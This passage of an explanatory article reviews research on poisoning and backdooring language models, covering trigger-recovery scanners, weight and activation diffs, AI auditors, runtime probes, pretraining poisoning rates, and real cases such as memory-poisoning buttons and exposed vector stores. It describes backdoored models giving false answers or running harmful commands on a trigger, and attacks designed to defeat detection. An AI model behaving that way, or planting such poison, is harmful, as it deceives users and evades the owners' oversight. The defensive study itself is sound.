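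Questioning the model directly also works badly. The secret-loyalty study used Petri, an automated tester from Anthropic, on poisoned Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The poisoned models mostly scored about the same as the originals unless Petri was given both the politician and the circumstances that triggered the behaviour. Asking the models outright whether they had a secret loyalty never revealed one.

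*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender cannot find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, partly because models have countless harmless behaviours of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when a message asks for Spanish. The argument is convincing in the shop's case, because a 7-day limit for one brand could be a genuine exception and nothing inside the model marks it as false. But it does not hold for every backdoor, since some leave traces that a scanner can find even when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aim.

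### Recovering an unknown trigger

Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned part especially well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on this. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 different settings, so that the model reproduces scraps of its training data. It then extracts strings that keep recurring and tests each one by placing it before ordinary questions.

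The scanner then scores each string on three effects triggers tend to have. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the message, and its output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from its normal answer. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one often works.

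The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) trained to give one fixed hostile reply, and it found a working trigger for five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so an organisation that fine-tuned a model through a company's online service couldn't use it. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It also depends on a fixed trigger phrase appearing in the memorised text. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responded to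 a topic, and only one text related to that topic. It ranked second when they scored the texts by how differently two models processed them internally, so the ranking gave a hint of the topic, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

Hughes and colleagues searched more directly, inserting each of about 24,000 candidate words into some 150 test requests and ranking the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This is close to a best case, since the researchers had put the trigger on the list, knew where in the request it belonged and knew which behaviour to look for. Some first-place rankings also mean little, because on one model 97% of the random words produced the unwanted behaviour too. Three methods for constructing a trigger from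 scratch never found the real one and instead produced text that broke the model's safeguards in general.

### Reading the weights and activations

An owner who has the original model can look at what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. The raw ranking was almost useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned versions:

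z = (score in the suspect model − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The token with the highest z was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method does not require running the suspect model.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods of finding what fine-tuning changed in a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Some methods compare weights, and others compare output probabilities or activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Each method produces ranked lists of words that should describe what changed. The best one, which compares weights, put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to recognise it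 in the lists.

Both papers also show that an attacker who controls the training run can design it to defeat a detection method, often without weakening the backdoor. This matters a great deal if the shop downloads a tuned model or adapter from a stranger, but less if the shop does its own training, because a contractor who only supplies conversations doesn't control the run.

The shop would have a different problem, because a method for finding triggers can also flag harmless phrases. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmless model on the same requests, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their method ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless model as in the backdoored one, because it detects phrases the model has learned to recognise, whether or not they activate a backdoor. Training on the shop's records without poisoned examples would still teach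 a model dozens of product names, including the jacket brand.

Someone who already knows a trigger can see very clearly in a model's activations when it is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained a second network to break the activations into features, some of which distinguished triggered requests from others almost perfectly. But switching off a feature that detected the trigger didn't always stop the behaviour, so finding a backdoor this way doesn't necessarily give the owner a way to disable it.

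### AI agents as auditors

Egler and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, carry out the entire audit. It received the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, investigated them with the tools it was given, and assigned a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, all built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and ran 20 audits of each model for every set of tools.

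| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test with harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions, and tests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the full dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

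Access to the fine-tuning data helped the auditor most. Ordinary testing fails when testers don't know the trigger, but an auditor that had seen it in the examples could add it to the test requests. In one attack, harmful examples made up 1% of an otherwise harmless set, about the same share as the contractor's 60 in 5,000. The auditor tended to miss this attack when it looked at only a few examples, but found it with the full summaries.

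The paper's headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so moving from no false alarms to a 1% rate meant accepting just one, yet this raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. The 45.3% detection rate with no false alarms looks more reliable. Having a second agent review ten separate audits before deciding raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4% when the auditors could only read the data and question both models.

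Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and stronger models may well do better now, but the auditor's instructions are a more lasting limit for the shop. In these tests the customer was the attacker, and the auditor was told mainly to check whether the tuned model would help with harmful requests. A model that gives the wrong refund period would pass that audit unless the shop rewrote the instructions and included its own policy.

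### Watching the model in use

A backdoor that escapes every earlier check can still be caught when a customer's request triggers it. One way is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations on each request. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes on deliberately backdoored models reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered request would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger.

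Another monitor, Watch the Weights, flags requests whose activations line up unusually well with the directions that fine-tuning changed most. Petrowitsch and colleagues say it stops up to 100% of triggered requests with under 1% false alarms, while Khilar gives the full range as 56% to 100%. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them mention the jacket brand, the monitor would flag between five and ten of those and up to 100 harmless ones. Staff could review them all, but they might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

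These tests mostly used backdoors that change a model's behaviour drastically, such as from helpful to hostile. A wrong number in an otherwise normal answer may change the activations much less. The shop could have software compare every answer that states a refund period with the written policy. This check works whatever the trigger is and needs no access to the activations, but it covers only subjects on which the shop has a written rule.

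### What further clean training removes

Training the model again on clean data doesn't require finding the poisoned examples first, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. It worked for Souly and colleagues, who used 100,000 clean examples. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, also made the backdoors harder to detect.

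Results may vary because clean examples that never mention the jacket brand weaken its link to the 7-day answer only as a side effect. The link probably weakens faster with larger training steps and more data. It can also persist at a level too low for tests to detect, as Sanderson and colleagues found with preference training.

Researchers can use the trigger to test whether clean training removed the backdoor. The shop doesn't know the trigger, so its test results would look as normal after retraining as they did before.

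More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes one that trains a model to behave properly while its activations are deliberately disturbed. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, and it didn't require knowing the trigger. A cruder option is to cut parts out of the model. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, the success rate of backdoors designed to bypass refusals fell from 21% to about 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. They appeared more often than before when 90% of a model's parts were removed, even though the model's knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

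The shop can improve its odds by including genuine refund conversations about every brand it sells in the clean data. Some of them will directly contradict the contractor's lie, even though nobody knows which brand it was about. This wouldn't help against a trigger unrelated to products, such as an unusual phrase. In that case, going back to a version of the model from before the poisoned training is safer than trying to train the backdoor away.

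## How do these attacks differ from poisoning pretraining data?

The shop's assistant also depends on data the shop never handled, because another company pretrained the model on text from a huge number of websites. Anyone who published on one of those sites had some chance of contributing. The table compares poisoning at that stage with poisoning a vector store or a fine-tuning set. The amounts are rough because they come from experiments on particular models.

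| | Vector store | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A document that the store copies in | Training examples or preference votes | A public page that a crawler copies and the developer's filters keep |
| Amount needed in tests | One to five entries per question | About 5 to 100 examples for a simple backdoor | 250 documents for gibberish, far more for control of an agent |
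| Delay before effect | Until the store next updates | Until the next training job | Until the developer releases a new model |
| Systems reached | Those that search the store | Those that run the tuned model | Potentially every product built on the model |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the entry | Until the owner replaces the model, unless later training removes the behaviour | Until the deployer changes models, unless later training removes the behaviour |
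| Visible to the deployer | The entry's text | The examples, if the deployer has them | Usually none of the data |
| Who can repair it | The deployer | Whoever trained the model | Mainly the model's developer |

### What an attacker needs access to

To poison a company's vector store or fine-tuning set, an attacker needs a way to add or alter data that the company uses. Poisoning pretraining data doesn't require such access, because developers copy so much of the public web. But the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will copy, or which of those will get through the filters.

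Wikipedia is a partial exception because its operator publishes scheduled snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and developers train on those. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot made before they do keeps the vandalized version permanently. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses past edits to estimate that an attacker with good timing could get malicious changes into a snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%.

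The researchers made no edits themselves. Their 6.5% estimate also leaves out edit limits and bans on accounts or addresses, which they expect would keep a real attacker below that figure. PoisonedRAG applies the figure to vector stores, but it holds only for stores built from snapshots. A store that copied the live page every night would normally pick up the volunteers' correction in the next copy.

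### Is pretraining data too vast to poison?

Earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens for every trillion in the training set. This gave some support to the argument, which people often make, that a few bad pages can't matter among trillions of tokens.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the size of the training set. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Some of the smaller models got half or double the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran every combination three times.

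The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. To detect this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a probability of 1%. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough to backdoor any model reliably.

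A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for a model with 600 million weights. The attack still worked when a larger training set made that share more than 20 times smaller. Similarly, the team's fine-tuning attacks kept working when the researchers added clean examples.

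Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an average attack success rate of 96% on a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 25% in a single run on a model with 1.5 billion.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, based on a single artificial neuron trained on synthetic data. If π is the poisoned share of the data and α is the strength of the trigger, the attack needs

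α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it

With feature learning, the neuron can adapt what it detects and become a detector for the trigger. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it. The paper presents this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of documents. But the required strength still rises as the share falls, so the result better explains why dilution is a weak defence than why the number would be constant.

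Pretraining datasets are so large that an attacker can't be sure a planted page will be included. Anthropic, which took part in the 72-model study, considers this the attacker's main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could add more poisoned text by making that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations on saved pages, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying these gives

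0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. Most of the failures are pages with no comment section, and excluding those lowers the number to about 6,300. That is a lot of spam, but automated spam campaigns are not new. However, the researchers posted no comments on real sites and tested only one set of filters, so spam protection or another developer's filters could make success much less likely.

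Text in automated advertisements never reached the training data, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that one company was better than another.

The sheer size of a pretraining dataset doesn't dilute poisoned documents enough to make them harmless, though it's partly true that attackers have a harder time getting documents into it. The case that pretraining is hard to poison also looks stronger for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish, once a model has gone through the rest of its training.

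### Does the poison survive later training?

The 72 models had only been through pretraining. Developers normally add supervised fine-tuning and preference training before release, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of these steps. In a smaller experiment, they gave a partly trained model a backdoor that made it switch languages, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

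In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect: writing gibberish, repeating the user's private prompt, and favouring certain products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after the later training.

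The gibberish attack also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens. That is only about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so their gibberish backdoor might well have survived too. The result is much weaker evidence about whether harmful behaviour would survive.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the most direct evidence since then. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The later training used clean data and included fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. The table shows results for the largest model after all stages. The attack counts as successful on a test prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

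| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens, roughly | Kind of trigger | Prompts with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100 million | Ordinary text in the user's request | 92.7% |
| 500,000 | 100 million | Rare text planted in what the agent reads | 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | Rare text | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | Rare text | 1.4% |
| 250 | 50,000 | Ordinary text | 0% |

Pretraining backdoors can therefore survive a full course of clean training and still lead to harmful actions. But the 92.7% rate depends on allowing 32 tries, and the rate for a single try was 50.9%. The design of the poison also mattered greatly, since documents of another kind, making up the same share of the data, reached only 3.2%.

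All five models trained with 250 poisoned documents ended at 0%. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because these documents were much shorter and contained about an eighth as many tokens in total. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, since it had slightly more poisoned tokens than theirs. It produced the harmful command in 0.07% of single tries. Claims that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent go well beyond the evidence.

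The researchers ran each setting with fewer than 500,000 poisoned documents only once, and the results are noisy. A model with 1.7 billion weights and 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare trigger, more than the larger model averaged with 500,000.

It is also unclear whether larger models retain poison better. In the agent study, the attack's success rate with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the shift in preference in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% in one with 1.3 billion. One possible reason for the conflicting results is that clean training data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so training on it changes the response to that trigger less than it changes a general preference. But Zhang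 and colleagues found lasting preferences in models with up to 7 billion weights, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Poisoned fine-tuning data is usually followed by less training than poisoned pretraining data, because the owner's fine-tuning comes last. When more training follows, the results vary. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, but that backdoors designed to last remained more effective. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning for an unrelated task.

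Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned already backdoored agents to add a second, known backdoor. Across 115 experiments, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new behaviour. Fine-tuning a downloaded model might therefore remove a backdoor by accident, but not reliably.

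### How soon the attack works, and how far it spreads

Poisoning a vector store or fine-tuning set can affect a deployed system sooner than poisoning pretraining data. A false returns policy can mislead a customer as soon as a shop's software indexes it, and poisoned conversations can take effect after the shop's next training job. Poisoned web pages must first be crawled and pass filtering, and the model then goes through weeks or months of pretraining and later training before release. In the meantime, the attacker usually can't check whether the poison got in or correct a mistake, so pretraining is poorly suited to spreading false information about details that change often, such as seasonal refund terms.

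An attacker who poisons pretraining data may reach many more systems. One pretrained model can be used in thousands of products. Different developers also train on much of the same text, so a single planted page could end up in several companies' models. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other well-known corpora.

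Poisoned pretraining data can reach a deployed system without controlling its answers. If pretraining had taught a model that a shop allows refunds for only 7 days, the shop's assistant would still retrieve the real policy and probably follow it. Poisoning pretraining data works better for behaviour that no retrieved document would correct, such as a general bias or a response to a trigger.

Like poisoned pretraining data, poisoned vector store documents and fine-tuning sets can affect more than one organisation. A poisoned product page from a jacket maker might go into the vector stores of every shop that sells the jacket, and a poisoned adapter affects everyone who uses it.

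### What the deployer can see and repair

The shop can read a suspicious entry in its vector store and delete it without asking anyone. It can read its own fine-tuning conversations, remove the false ones and retrain from the original model. If it downloaded a model that someone else tuned, it may have neither the training examples nor a clean version to go back to.

Organizations that deploy a model normally can't see its pretraining data, and ordinary tests do little to reveal poison in it. In the agent study, poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Fine-tuning a poisoned model doesn't make the problem more visible either. The MetaBackdoor model scored 91.55% on its new task, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start.

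The shop can switch to another model, but only the developer can remove the poisoned pages and pretrain again. Graf and colleagues warn that this may be necessary. Because pretraining is expensive, few developers would repeat it over one customer's complaint, and most would probably try further training first.

### Does it matter that the weights stay clean?

Poisoning a vector store leaves the model unchanged. It is easier to undo than poisoning pretraining data and affects fewer questions, but it can do just as much harm to the people it affects, such as a customer who loses a refund because of a false document. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, treats both poisoned retrieval data and poisoned training data as lasting corruption, although the first acts when the system answers and the second acts through the weights.

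A stored entry can also outlast the model. If the shop switches to a newer language model, any backdoor in the old model's weights disappears, but the false returns policy stays in the store and the new model will retrieve it. Xu and colleagues point out that planted content can persist across queries and sessions.

A poisoned entry may also end up affecting the model's weights. Suppose the assistant tells customers for three months that the refund period is 7 days, and the shop then uses those conversations as fine-tuning examples. The false policy is now in the training data, and deleting the original entry won't remove it.

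### Why the percentages don't compare

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, reports PoisonedRAG's five documents per question and the 250 documents for pretraining in the same paragraph. The five documents change the answer to one question, so the 100 questions in that experiment took 500 documents. The 250 pretraining documents create one behaviour that can appear after any prompt containing the trigger. Because the two attacks have different effects, these counts don't show that vector stores are 50 times easier to poison.

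Converting the amounts to percentages makes the comparison worse.

| Experiment | Poison | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one question | 5 texts | 0.00019% | Texts in the store |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuning, German backdoor | 90 examples | 0.09% | Examples in the largest training set |
| Pretraining, largest models | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Tokens in the training set |

The vector store and pretraining figures are almost the same by coincidence. The vector store's percentage means little, since adding unrelated texts lowers it without making the attack any harder. The fine-tuning figure is more than 500 times the pretraining one mainly because fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so it doesn't mean that fine-tuning is 500 times harder to poison.

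The reported results also measure different things. PoisonedRAG's 97% is the share of questions that got the attacker's answer, while the agent study's 92.7% is a success rate with 32 tries allowed per prompt. Souly and colleagues' main pretraining result is a rise in perplexity rather than a success rate.

Even within pretraining, estimates of how much data an attacker could poison can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia that could be poisoned by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one training set, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that set. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The first result is about 60 times the second, partly because the corpora differ and partly because the 4.3% share counts tokens while the 0.067% share counts documents.

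## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers planted the poison themselves. Their results show what an attacker with access could do, but not how often anyone tries. Public evidence of real attacks is limited. Businesses have tried to plant text in other people's AI assistants, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider poisoned the fine-tuning data of a deployed language-model product.

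| Case | Kind of evidence | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses write recommendations into assistants' memory | Confirmed use, for promotion | Many attempts, unknown effect on users |
| A network of websites floods the web with propaganda | Confirmed publication, disputed purpose | Chatbots sometimes repeat it |
| A journalist publishes a false article about himself | Demonstration on live products | Chatbots repeated it |
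| Owners leave vector databases open to the internet | Exposed systems | Strangers could read data, no known tampering |
| A researcher backdoors an open model for under $100 | Demonstration on the researcher's own copy | The backdoor worked |
| A blogger uploads a poisoned fine-tuning dataset | Unverified claim | None |

### What an incident count leaves out

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published a new edition of its list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) says it based the list on thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify.

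Data and model poisoning ranks fifth on the list, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings rank ninth. Both fell one place from the previous edition. Invicti gives no number of incidents for either category, and the ranks can't stand in for one, because three quarters of the weight comes from a vote among practitioners and only one quarter from the incidents. Suppose the vote and the incident data each gave a risk a score from 0 to 1. A risk with 0.8 from the voters and no recorded incidents would get

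0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6

A risk with a voter score of 0.4 and the highest possible incident score would get 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55, and so rank lower. The votes had a similar effect on prompt injection, which includes the embedded instructions described earlier. It ranked first, although the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten.

A count for each category would still not match the attacks covered here. An instruction planted in a vector store could be recorded as prompt injection, and a downloaded model that had been tampered with as a supply chain incident. If the shop's assistant told a customer that the refund period was 7 days, whoever recorded the complaint would probably call it misinformation. Misinformation did much worse in the incident record than in the vote. Most of those incidents are presumably ordinary model errors, but a poisoned answer would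 look the same to the person who reported it.

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, explains the low number of prompt injection incidents by saying that security teams work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. Extending this explanation to poisoning would require further evidence. Poisoning may be missing from the databases because defenders blocked it, because owners never noticed it, or because hardly anyone attempted it. An incident count can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for the shop.

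Vulnerability databases are also built mainly to list flaws in named software. A false document in one company's vector store is not a flaw in the software that runs it, and other companies can't fix anything by learning about it. If the shop found a false returns policy, it would most likely delete the entry and tell nobody outside the company.

### Businesses that write to assistants' memory

The best-documented real cases involve assistants that remember things between conversations. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct promotional prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

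A company's web page offers a button that promises an AI summary. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or cite in future. If the assistant saves this instruction, the company may get favourable treatment in conversations weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the click. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store. This takes little skill, because free code and website plugins already exist for it.

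Unlike most embedded instructions, the command in this method arrives as the user's own message rather than in a retrieved document, so an assistant that perfectly separated documents from instructions would still have a reason to obey it.

Microsoft's figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The company says that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its researchers did demonstrate the technique with a made-up website, which appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source after the click. This shows that the text was stored, but not that it changed the assistant's later recommendations. In laboratory tests of agent memory, stored text often failed to change later actions. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions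 to the wrong supplier is hypothetical, although the company later writes in the same article that "this isn't a thought experiment".

The true number of such prompts is probably well above 50, because the sample would not include a button that nobody linked to in an email. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed or how many people clicked, so its figures don't show a rate.

Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that shows people advertisements they didn't ask for. The comparison seems about right, because the companies wanted sales and nothing suggests that they tried to steal data or money. But the same button could contain a more harmful instruction and still look the same to the user on the page.

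Retellings of the case have already introduced errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at over 50. Microsoft counted 50 prompts and 31 companies, so the entry overstates the number of companies by more than 60%. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated.

### Web pages that AI search tools repeat

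An assistant that searches the live web takes in text from many more writers than the shop's vector store does. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether such assistants would repeat a false claim by posting an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers were repeating it. This was easy because nobody else had written about the subject. A false page about a well-covered topic would have had to outrank many accurate ones.

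The Pravda network may be doing something similar for political ends. This large group of pro-Russian websites publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so some researchers suspected that its articles are meant for AI systems. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to the network's sites. They argue that chatbots use these sites mainly when better sources on a subject are scarce.

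NewsGuard asked some leading questions, which probably explains part of the gap. The lower figure, though not zero, seems a better guide to what an ordinary user would see. Neither test can establish what the network's owners intended or fully separate the effects of search from those of training. When a chatbot links to one of the sites, it has probably just retrieved the page, but a story repeated without a link could come from search or training.

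### Vector databases open to the internet

UpGuard (2025), a security company, found 1,170 databases running Chroma, an open-source vector store, that anyone on the internet could reach in April 2025. When UpGuard requested their contents, 406 of them, about a third, returned some data without a login. The rest returned an error or held nothing.

According to Chroma's documentation, the software requires no login unless the owner turns that feature on. A developer trying it on a laptop doesn't need one, but the missing login becomes a problem when the same set-up moves to a public server.

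Most of the 406 databases seemed to be experiments containing little of value. About 60% held more than one collection of documents, which suggests that somebody had done more than install the program. Some appeared to supply real chatbots. Several described apartments and hotels in and around India, including their amenities, and one held customer support chats from an e-commerce service.

UpGuard's survey found 406 databases that strangers could read, and strangers could probably have altered many of them too. UpGuard warns that anonymous users can update a database that has no login, and in a separate demonstration it added misleading documents, removed correct ones and replaced others. The survey itself used only commands that read data. Testing whether strangers could make changes would have meant tampering with other people's systems.

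Write access of this kind would give an attacker more power than attackers had in the experiments on poisoned retrieval, where they could add texts but had to compete with the genuine ones. Someone with full control of the shop's vector store could delete the real returns policy and leave a single false entry as the only document about refund periods.

Orca Security found exposed databases on several other platforms. They held medical records, identity numbers and passwords, and in one case its researchers used login details from a store of support tickets to get into customers' accounts on other services. Orca doesn't report how many databases it found or whether its researchers could have written to them. Both companies sell products that find such exposures, so they have a commercial reason to look for alarming examples, but whether a stranger can access a database can be tested directly.

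Neither company reports that anyone had poisoned an exposed store, but their searches were not designed to detect poisoning. A researcher who downloads a hotel's opening hours cannot tell from them whether they are correct. Orca also points to MongoDB, an older kind of database. By 2017, tens of thousands of MongoDB databases had been exposed because they were similarly set up without a login, and both researchers and attackers found them.

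### A poisoned model for under $100

The most widely reported demonstration of 2026 targeted a model rather than a vector store. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, July 2026) reports that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (TechNews, 2026) identifies the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (ThreatCluster, 2026), an automated summary of news coverage, says ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run code from a remote source.

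Paxton-Fear chose the model, wrote the examples and ran the training. An attacker who poisons someone else's fine-tuning data controls only some of the examples. The contractor in the shop's case can't raise the learning rate, remove clean conversations that interfere with the poisoned ones, or test the result and try again. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can greatly change the number of poisoned examples needed, so Paxton-Fear's ten examples are weak evidence of how many the contractor would need.

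The demonstration is better evidence of a different risk, that the shop could download a backdoored model from a sharing platform. Anyone can now afford to make such a model, so the main obstacle is getting somebody to use it. Checking the shop's own conversations, however carefully, would not protect it from a model that was already backdoored.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a LoRA adapter to put a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs. The models inserted malicious code when working on particular software and wrote normal code otherwise. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model files can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

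Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) stated on July 10 that no public evidence showed deliberate poisoning of widely used open-source models. This admission is more believable because Semgrep has an interest in making the risk look serious. But the same article argues that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a model's weights. If that is even roughly true, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. The statement also covers only widely used models, and sharing platforms hold many obscure ones.

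### The dataset nobody can check

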